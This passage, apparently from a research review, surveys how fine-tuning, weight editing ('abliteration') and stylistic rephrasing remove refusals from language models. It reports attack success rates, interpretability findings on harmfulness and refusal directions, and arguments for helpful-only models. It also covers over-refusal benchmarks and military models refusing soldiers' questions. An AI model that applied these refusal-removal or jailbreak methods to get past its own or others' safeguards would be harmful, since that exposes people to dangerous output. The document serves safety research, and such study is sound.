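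Training on pairs did make the model follow instructions somewhat more precisely. InFoBench breaks each instruction into separate requirements and counts how many an answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. For example, when asked to put keywords after each question and separate them with semicolons, the model trained on answers alone put them before the questions and used commas.

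Refusal worked similarly. When An and colleagues added 100 to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, again with no requests attached, the models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on pairs. They needed more examples to do so, but no example had shown them which requests to refuse. Base models evidently learn a good deal about both instructions and harm from pretraining, and a small amount of fine-tuning determines how they respond.

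This suggests that obedience data brings out an existing ability to follow instructions more than it creates a new one. A safety-aligned model can already carry out most of the tasks it declines, so removing refusal changes which tasks it attempts and has little effect on how well it does them. The evidence is indirect because An and colleagues trained base models on ordinary answers, not obedience data.

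### Fewer false refusals without obedience

False refusals, or refusals of harmless requests, are common enough that *OR-Bench* (2024) provides 80,000 prompts to test for them and reports results for 32 models. Removing all refusals would solve the problem, but several experiments suggest that developers can remove many false refusals and keep most justified ones.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim split the answers in a safety dataset into a stock refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then trained base models on ordinary instructions plus different versions of 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test when trained on both parts, and 71% when trained on the explanation alone. Its compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench stayed at 2%, but rose from 2% to 6% on a second harmful set.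 Average scores on six tests of general ability differed by less than a point. The stock refusal seems to teach the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Most of a harmful request is harmless text, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video, and refusal training links that text to refusal too. The team rewrote harmful training requests to remove only the harm. A model trained only on refusals declined all of these harmless rewrites. When ordinary data was mixed into the training, the model declined 71%, and the rate fell to 45% as the team reworded the requests to be less like the originals.

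Xue and colleagues then used such rewrites, paired with helpful answers, as training data. A Llama 3 model trained on refusals and about 22,000 Alpaca examples had refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When 248 of the matched examples replaced the Alpaca data, the model refused 1%. The attack success rate on one test of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training. The model still refused 59% of the hardest harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*. Another limitation is that the researchers detected refusals by matching phrases.

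### Refusals in military models

Some professions need answers that a general-purpose model is likely to withhold. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, studied the problem at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that a soldier might commonly ask and that an AI model might classify as unsafe. The team tested 31 public models and three military models on these questions.

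Refusal rates among the public models ranged from 26% for DeepSeek R1 to 98% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45%. Some models deflected instead, with a vague answer or a change of subject, and one did so 21% of the time. Military fine-tuning did not necessarily reduce refusals. EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter model, a version of gpt-oss-20b trained on military material, refused 97% of the questions, the same as the original gpt-oss-20b.

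These figures do not measure how often soldiers meet refusals in practice, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke them. Some of the refusals also may not be mistakes. A question about terrorist tactics may be legitimate from a soldier, but a public model cannot check who is asking.

To remove the refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it. The technique, called abliteration, suppresses a refusal direction in the model's internal activity. They made versions with weaker and stronger edits and tested each on military and general tasks.

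| Version of EdgeRunner 20B | Questions answered | Military tasks | General tasks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Moderate edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | +4.4% |
| Strong edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | +5.8% |

Answering two-thirds more of the questions therefore lowered task scores only a little, while approaching full compliance lowered them a lot. The strongest edits reduced both the task scores and the share of questions answered. The answer rate somewhat overstates the benefit because it counts answers whether or not they are right.

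In this literature, removing refusal seems to go with better instruction following only on IFEval, and some or all of that gain is probably not real. A barely edited version that refused as often as the original also scored 2.8% higher, so at least part of the rise is unrelated to refusal. An abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B instead lost 8% on IFEval and 28% on a graduate-level science test. The moderate edit to EdgeRunner's model also lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 13%.

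FitzGerald and colleagues treat abliteration as a stopgap. They recommend training military models from an earlier stage without the safety data that causes these refusals, but they did not build such a model. Their recommendation is consistent with Ko and colleagues' finding that a model that never learned to refuse keeps more of its ability than one that lost refusal later.

### When skill and harmful compliance rise together

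Fine-tuning improves models at the tasks it trains, and it may also make them better at harmful tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. They fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of writing code and, separately, three of the same models on harmless examples of using websites. None of the data mentioned obedience. The table shows some of the results from before and after fine-tuning.

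| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

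Hahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between capability and safety. But an agent can fail to complete a harmful task because it refuses or because it tries and fails. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, harmful completions rose by 28 percentage points, while refusals fell by 17 points and tasks it neither refused nor completed fell by 11. Most of the increase therefore matches the drop in refusals, and the rest looks like greater competence.

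On web tasks, Qwen's greater competence explains the entire rise in the number of harmful tasks it completed. After fine-tuning, it refused more harmful tasks but completed four times as many as before, because it had previously failed at most of what it tried. GLM-4-9B, a third open model, showed the same pattern on the web, with smaller rises in both refusals and completions. GPT-4o-mini's refusals barely changed. Llama showed the opposite pattern on code, where its refusals nearly vanished while its success on harmless tasks did not change.

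A more capable agent is more dangerous when it complies, so the rise in harmful completions matters whatever its cause. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Restoring refusal would help Llama, but Qwen rarely refused even before fine-tuning.

Skill and loss of refusal can also come from different examples. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the examples in the Tulu 3 data that erode safety. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. The study compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples with those of known unsafe answers and deleted the 20% that matched most closely. Models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22%. Their scores on general, coding, mathematical and medical tests mostly held or improved. If models had to lose refusal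 to gain ability, deleting those examples should have lowered the scores more.

### The case for obedient models

Builders of obedient models mostly justify them for reasons other than better instruction following, such as their use in testing. A helpful-only model reveals dangerous abilities that refusal would hide, and it gives researchers a baseline for comparison. Zhao and Dong suggest that if a safety-aligned model's harmful answers resemble those of a model with no limits, its safety training has failed at that point. They released their models because outside researchers had no access to the ones that large companies use internally.

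How useful such a test is depends on how the builder removed refusal. The edited Gemma lost 28% of its score on graduate-level science along with its refusals, so testing it would understate what the original could do. Public release also gives the model to people who want it for reasons other than testing, and developers can run their own tests without releasing it.

Another argument is that users, not the developer, should decide what a model does. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a Nous Research model trained to follow system prompts and instructions "*exactly* and neutrally", whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for its successor on a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, and Hermes 4 scored 57 in its reasoning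 mode, against 51 for Grok 4, 11 for GPT-5 and 5 for gpt-oss-20b.

Even this test rewards refusing requests that involve harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, or suicide and self-harm. FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the refusals that hinder soldiers. The dispute is therefore mostly about what models should refuse and who decides. False refusals are a weak reason to remove all refusal, because better training data can greatly reduce them. *OR-Bench* also calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can often give a useful response without the harmful part.

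The strongest argument for helpful-only models may be Ko and colleagues' point about custom safety policies. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers against a written policy, then train the second model on the grades. A safety-aligned grader tends to apply the policy it was trained on instead of the one it is given. If a company's policy permits chemical facts that anyone can find online, the grader may still mark them as harmful.

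The team asked models to pick the more helpful answer in each of 196 pairs where that answer was also the harmful one. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 19%, the ordinary Llama-based model 30% and the helpful-only version 70%. Among the variants the team trained, those that refused less tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.93 between refusals and accuracy.

GPT-4o's scores are so far below chance that they show safety training distorts this kind of judgement. But the test only includes pairs where the harmful answer should win, so a model that ignored harm would do well on it. The test does not show that a helpful-only model can apply a *stricter* policy when asked, and such models often respond poorly to instructions to refuse. Ko and colleagues intend their model as a component for training safer ones and do not propose deploying it to the public.

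## What changes inside an obedient model

A model that has stopped refusing may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and answer anyway. Behavioural tests cannot separate these cases, because both produce harmful answers. A model that still makes the distinction should be easier to repair, since it only needs to act on it again. A provider could also monitor the distinction inside the model, even when it no longer affects the answer. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. Most of the evidence suggests that obedient models still register harm, but it is weaker than it first appears.

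### How researchers read a model's layers

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. The list passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each layer has two components that add their output to the list: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

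A list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as harmfulness can correspond to a direction in that space. Researchers usually find the direction by subtraction. They run *n* harmful and *n* harmless requests through the model, record the activations *x* at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

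A probe then scores a new request by how far its activations lie along *d*. If the scores separate harmful from harmless requests, that layer contains information about harm that a simple calculation can extract. A common measure of success is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

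A refusal direction *r* comes from the same kind of subtraction, between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. Adding *r* to the activations *x* while the model runs (*x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength) makes refusal more likely, and removing it (*x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, with *r* scaled to length 1) makes refusal less likely. Unlike a probe, which only detects a direction, these interventions show how it affects the model's behavior.

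Activation patching is another intervention. Researchers run a model on two inputs, or two versions of a model on one input, and copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. If the second output changes to match the first, the copied activations contained whatever caused the outputs to differ.

### Recognising harm and completing a refusal

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used these tools to compare obedience data with openly harmful data. The team fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat on Qi and colleagues' ten identity-shifting examples and another on ten explicit-compliance examples. In both, the average harmfulness score rose from close to 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, and the judge gave its worst score to about 75% of the answers. Because the team chose versions with closely matching scores, any internal differences between the models do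 not simply reflect a difference in how harmful they had become.

They divided refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, opening the answer with a refusal, and completing that refusal without giving harmful content. To trace the first stage in the original model, they wrote 55 harmful requests and made a harmless version of each by changing as few words as possible. Patching between the two versions showed that information about the harmful words moved to the template text after the request at around layer 10, and to the last token of the prompt at around layer 14. Later layers turned this information into a signal to refuse.

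The team then built probes from the original model's activations at that last token and applied the same probes to both fine-tuned copies. In the original, the probes separated harmful and harmless requests well from about layer 14 onward. They worked almost identically on the obedient copy. On the explicit-compliance copy, they worked in the middle layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19. The pattern held on a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

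| Stage of refusal | After identity-shifting examples | After explicit-compliance data |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Close to the original at every layer | Intact in the middle layers, damaged in the upper ones |
| Opening with a refusal | Scores of the usual opening words fall by 3.9 on average | Scores fall by 7.0 on average |
| Completing a refusal | More unsafe completions | Fewer unsafe completions, but still many |

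The second row gives the scores that the model converts into probabilities for its first token. A fall of 3.9 cuts a word's odds about 50-fold against a word whose score stays the same, and a fall of 7.0 cuts them about 1,100-fold. Both kinds of training raised the scores of affirmative openings by about 4, mainly through the last layer's MLP. The explicit-compliance data also lowered the scores of refusal words through MLPs between layers 18 and 23, where the probes began to fail. The identity-shifting examples had little such effect. In the obedient model, the push towards refusal therefore seems to have survived through most of the layers before a stronger push towards compliance overrode it.

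For the third stage, Leong and colleagues began each answer with the opening of a refusal by the original model, let the fine-tuned model continue, and checked the completion with a safety classifier. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, the fine-tuned models still produced unsafe completions about half as often as they did without one. The obedient model generally did worse than the explicit-compliance one, and adding Meta's safety-oriented system prompt helped only a little.

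The model that better preserved its recognition of harm was therefore less able to finish a refusal. Whatever the probes detected did little to stop the model from complying once its answer had begun. The result also shows that identity-shifting examples change more than the model's first few words, since supplying the opening words of a refusal did not restore the rest.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same failure without supplying the opening of the answer. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on explicit-compliance data and grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. Where that probability was above 0.9, 22 of 32 answers still went on to harmful content. Across all 110 requests, 83 answers did. Counting refusal phrases at the start of answers would have badly overstated this model's safety.

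Leong and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the earlier finding that obedience depends on the system prompt. Both of their models were about as harmful without the system prompts as with them, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo regained most of its refusals under an ordinary prompt. They don't make clear whether they removed the prompts only when testing or from the training examples as well. If they removed them from both, nothing in the training data tied obedience to a particular prompt, and the two findings are compatible. Otherwise, Llama 2's obedience must have generalised more widely than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

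Their study covers a single model, which they chose for its unusually thorough safety training. They concluded that the identity-shifting examples moved the activations at right angles to the direction of harmfulness. Their evidence was that harmful and harmless requests moved by similar distances, but distance alone doesn't determine direction. The probe results support the conclusion better.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

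If the obedient model recognizes harm but does not refuse, recognizing harm and refusing must be at least partly separate inside it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama and Qwen models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They started from the observation that models refuse much less when the prompt lacks the template text that normally follows the user's request. Refusal may therefore arise while the model processes that text, after it has read the request.

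The team compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for other requests it answered. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

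This gave Zhao and colleagues a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They report that in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions represent different things.

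The team therefore devised an inversion test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the harmfulness direction, unlike the refusal direction, changes the model's judgement of the request.

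The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. A general push towards refusing would not produce "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must do something else. But "No" is itself a typical refusal word. When the request was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer to "No". The refusal direction therefore produces "No" whatever the request, so the test cannot show whether the model's underlying judgement stayed the same. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an author said that without the instruction to choose between two words, a model steered towards refusal sometimes ignored the question and declined to answer.

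Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely affected the harmfulness signal, but Leong and colleagues found that explicit-compliance data damaged recognition of harm in the upper layers. The choice of token probably explains much of the disagreement. Leong and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt, where Zhao's results suggest that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Fine-tuning may have removed the refusal signal from the upper layers while information about harm survived at the end of the request.

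Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to detect dangerous requests. On prompts that use persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model's refusals, their detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the task. They report that their detector kept working after fine-tuning.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. This may help to explain why the loss of refusal spreads so easily, because training that weakens a shared refusal signal would affect every category at once, including ones absent from the data. Tian and colleagues saw this kind of spread when 300 general harmful examples removed a coding model's refusal to write malicious code more thoroughly than either of two datasets about code did.

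Two other studies support the separation in different ways. *HARC* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which do not change the weights, and reports that models detect harmful content while writing it, even when they failed to detect that the request was harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes the opposite of an obedient model. Deleting a set of weights greatly reduced a model's ability to write harmful answers but left it able to detect and explain harm. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored its ability to write harmful answers.

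### Where refusal sits in the model

In the most influential account of refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) argued that a single direction controls it. Removing that direction made models stop refusing, and the abliteration method used on EdgeRunner's military model is based on this result. Later work has found that refusal is more complicated than this account suggests, but has not overturned it.

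In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals of requests that were harmful, were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacked or treated it as a person. In Google's Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the refusals sounded.

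Removing a direction had more selective effects. When the team removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for another kind of refusal. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds suppressed refusals generally. A model can therefore lose safety refusals and still say that it lacks the information to answer, so testing one kind of refusal may not show what has happened to the others.

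Pan et al. (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, likewise found one dominant refusal direction and several smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it. Some of the smaller ones correspond to features such as role-playing. Identity-shifting examples, which give the model a role, might weaken refusal through such a direction, but this would need to be tested on a model trained on those examples.

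Refusal directions also move during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked them through ordinary instruction fine-tuning in three models and found that they shifted most early in training and moved strongly in the layers closest to the output. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from a base model has limited effect on the same model after post-training. A direction measured before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor guide to refusal afterwards, and failing to restore refusal with the old direction does not prove that the model has lost all the mechanisms behind refusal.

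In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training to find which weights hold refusal. They tested the hybrids on harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In a pair of DeepSeek-based models, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 requests, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. Copying the MLP weights also produced more refusals in a pair of Llama models.

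The team then copied MLP weights four layers at a time, choosing at each step the block that added the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of requests. In five of the six searches, however, copying more blocks sometimes reduced refusal. These results do not show that refusal is stored only in layers 8 to 11. The MLPs in these models contain several times as many weights as the attention components, so some of the MLPs' advantage over attention may come from copying more of the safety-trained model.

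The role of these middle layers does not necessarily conflict with the damage that Leong and colleagues found near the output, because the two experiments tested different things. Zong and colleagues looked for weights that can add refusal to a model that lacks it, while Leong and colleagues looked for where fine-tuning overrides refusal in a model that already has it. Some defences freeze selected layers during fine-tuning. If the middle layers start the refusal process and the late layers determine the answer, protecting only one group would still leave the other open to change.

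### The routing account of benign fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training mainly teaches a model to connect the information it already has about harm to a refusal, and that later fine-tuning on benign data disrupts this connection while the information remains. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including versions they had given extra safety training.

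Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen. In a Llama model trained on about 10,000 additional safety examples, it rose from 0% to 59.6%. These rates are not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' much lower figures for Alpaca, because Guo's judge counted any unsafe answer as a success and the training differed. General ability suffered less, though Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions still fell from 69% to 55%. Qwen's score fell only from 74% to 70%, so its results are clearer evidence of damage specific to refusal.

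For each harmful request, the team first measured how sensitive the probability of refusal was to small changes in the weights of each part of the network, and found the direction of change with the greatest effect. After fine-tuning on the 100 examples, this maximum sensitivity had fallen in the middle layers but risen 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer's MLP, so refusal had become unusually easy to disturb close to the output. The matching rise for science questions was 1.2-fold.

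Guo and colleagues then used the logit lens, which reads the activations at each layer as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles how refusal was overridden in Leong's obedient model, although Guo's team used no obedience data.

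To test causation, the team used patching: they replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations at the position where the answer begins with those of the safety-trained model. This restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. The reverse replacement removed the margin and made compliance more likely than refusal.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only the conversion into word scores follows the final layer. Copying that layer's activations is close to copying the answer itself, so it would produce a similar result for almost any change in behaviour. Patching earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is more informative. It suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can turn even the safety-trained model's activations into compliance, as the routing account predicts. But each patch changed only one position in the text, and the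 later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at all the others, which would also weaken the effect of early patches.

The small number of examples needed to restore refusal is separate evidence for this account. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 benign ones, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. An and colleagues needed 100 to 500 examples to teach refusal to base models, so the fine-tuned models probably retained something that made relearning easier. Without any training, starting the answer with a fixed apology also cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with 256.

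The less thoroughly trained version therefore kept about 40% of its unsafe answers after a refusal opening, close to the half that Leong and colleagues found. The heavily trained version kept under 4%. How well a model completes a refusal seems to depend on its earlier safety training as well as the kind of fine-tuning data.

Guo and colleagues present routing as an alternative to the idea that a few examples weaken refusal because their gradients conflict with safety. In one comparison on a version of Llama, fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict produced an attack success rate of 54%, compared with 83% for 100 random examples. Avoiding conflict therefore reduced the loss of refusal but did not prevent it. Limiting the size of the changes to the model worked better when there were few examples. With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the Llama instruct model had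 an attack success rate of 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Tian and colleagues provide the clearest example of models that encode the difference between harmful and harmless requests but comply with both. They fine-tuned three models on explicit-compliance data until the models fulfilled 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests in the late layers, with an AUC above 0.97.

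However, Tian and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned model, so the probes could have found a different signal from the one refusal used to depend on. They acknowledge this and claim only that the information remains readable. Leong and colleagues reused the original model's probes, which is a stricter test because the signal had to stay in the same place. But neither method shows that the signal still affects the answer.

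Such probes may not even detect harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the datasets they were trained on but often failed on others. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29% in a second benchmark. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

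Wang and colleagues then kept the phrasing of harmful requests and replaced the harmful content, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the team reworded the same harmless content. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

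This is a serious problem for the claim that obedient models still recognise harm. Fine-tuning does not change the words of a request, so a probe that detects wording would work just as well afterwards, even if the model no longer represented harm. Leong's probes were trained on harmful requests and Alpaca tasks, which differ in style as well as harmfulness. Their success on a second dataset is reassuring but does not rule out that they detect wording. Zhao's inversion test is better evidence because changing the signal also changed the model's stated judgement, which could not be predicted from a probe that detected only wording.

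Even a genuine moral representation may play little part in refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by swapping parts of the model's moral representation between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping a larger part shifted the model's moral judgements further, but refusal stopped responding beyond a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to 0% but barely affected moral judgement. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broader moral content, so the result does not hold for every model.

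Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, removed refusal from a Qwen and a Llama model in three ways: supervised training on explicit-compliance data, anti-refusal reinforcement learning and abliteration. All the resulting models scored above 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Each model then rated harmful requests on whether they broke safety policy and how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them.

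The models trained with reinforcement learning rated the harmfulness of the requests about as the original models did, yet fulfilled them when asked directly. When a prompt told them to consider safety before answering, Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 4.99 to 1.53 and Llama's from 4.98 to 2.56. This is good evidence that the models can still identify harm and act on that recognition, although they ordinarily comply.

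After the supervised training, the models' ratings collapsed and the safety prompt had almost no effect, lowering Llama's harmfulness score only from 4.83 to 4.78. Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired the abliterated models and partly repaired those from reinforcement learning, but it did not help the supervised ones. Together with Tian's probe results, this suggests that researchers can still read information inside a model when the model can no longer report it or act on it.

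General damage to the model is another possible explanation. The supervised training cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 85% to less than 1%, and a model in that state may be unable to answer any rating question sensibly. The ten-example experiments reduced ability much less, so the collapse may be due more to harsh training than to explicit-compliance data.

None of these causal tests used identity-shifting examples. For models trained on such examples, the evidence that they still recognize harmful requests comes mainly from probes on one version of Llama 2. Kabir and Tiganj's rating questions and safety prompt would be a simple next test of whether an obedient model can state that a request is harmful and whether reminding it of this changes its answer.

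## How training style carries over into harmful answers

A model that stops refusing after fine-tuning often writes its harmful answers in the style of its training data. It may open with the same words, number its points or keep the same sympathetic tone. Researchers have also found that refusal drops most on harmful requests that resemble the training requests. Either finding could hold without the other. For example, a model fine-tuned on lists might comply with all harmful requests equally often and always answer in a list, or it might comply only when the user asks for a list.

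A model can fit its training examples by changing how it answers in general, or by tying the new behaviour to features of the training prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Conditional misalignment* that fine-tuning on bad behaviour causes some of both changes. If the same holds for the loss of refusal, the general change would carry the training style into answers to all kinds of requests, and the prompt-specific change would make the model more compliant when a request resembles the training prompts.

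### The first word of the answer

Leong and colleagues measured style most precisely, comparing their obedient copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat with the copy trained on explicit-compliance data. For the tokens that most often began an answer to a harmful request, they compared each token's average score before and after fine-tuning. The table gives some of the changes. A dash means the token was not among those listed for that model.

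| First token | After identity-shifting examples | After explicit-compliance data |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | −5.1 | −10.3 |
| "I" (as in "I cannot") | −6.6 | −14.9 |
| "Unfortunately" | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| "Here" | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| "Of" | +8.6 | – |
| "Ful" | +9.1 | – |
| "1" | – | +12.9 |
| "First" | – | +3.0 |

The explicit-compliance data boosted "1" the most, the usual start of a numbered list. The identity-shifting data instead boosted "Of" and "Ful". Leong and colleagues do not trace these two tokens to the data, but both fit the stock affirmative phrase that opens the identity-shifting answers. Each model seems to have replaced the apology with the openings of its own training answers.

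An example shows how large these changes are. The scores are logits, and the choice between two tokens depends only on the gap between their logits:

$$p(\text{Sorry}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Sorry}} - z_{\text{Of}})}}$$

Suppose "Sorry" leads "Of" by 8 before fine-tuning. A model choosing only between the two would pick "Sorry" 99.97% of the time. After fine-tuning on the identity-shifting examples, the gap is 8 − 5.1 − 8.6 = −5.7, and the probability of "Sorry" drops to about 0.3%.

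In this example, learning the new opening does more to remove the refusal than unlearning the old one. The fall in "Sorry" alone would leave it with a lead of 2.9 and a probability of 95%, so the model would still nearly always apologise. The rise in "Of" alone would cut the probability of "Sorry" to 35%. "Sorry" would stay ahead after both changes if its initial lead were more than 13.7.

These figures cover one model and one word per answer. They are averages over many harmful requests, so they cannot show whether refusal fell more for some kinds of request than for others.

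### Harmful requests that ask for a style

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *When Style Breaks Safety*, starting with models as their makers released them. They collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and used GPT-4o to separate each request's harmful aim from its style pattern, such as "create a list of". They then gave each request to 36 safety-aligned models, with and without the pattern.

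Attack success rates were higher with the pattern in 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models showed the largest increases, while Gemma and Llama models showed small increases or, in some cases, decreases. Neither model size nor release date made a significant difference.

Some of the increase may have little to do with style. Removing the pattern often leaves a fragment, such as the name of a type of weapon, that doesn't ask for anything in particular. A model may refuse the fragment or answer it harmlessly because it is unclear. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they added six styles to 50 harmful aims. Released models have no special weakness for lists. Asking for one raised the average attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

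Xiao and colleagues suspected that the effect came from training data. For the OLMo models, whose instruction data is public, the patterns that raised attack success shared more word pairs with that data than the patterns that did not. Models that gave more attention to the style pattern than to the harmful aim also tended to show larger increases in attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Both results are only correlations, and researchers disagree about how much attention weights reveal about a model's behaviour.

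The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. The team rewrote 1,000 harmless tasks from Alpaca in several forms, including a request for a list, a request for a poem and a version with no style pattern. GPT-4o answered every version. The team then fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the different styles, so the style changed while the subjects of the tasks stayed the same. They tested every copy on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in each form.

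All of the copies became more compliant, and the attack success rate rose most sharply when the harmful request had the same style as the training data. The effect was similar whether the pattern came at the start of the request ("Create a list to…") or at the end ("…by creating a list"). Replacing part of the training data with tasks that had no style pattern largely removed the sharp rise. Matching styles had the same effect for news stories and legal documents.

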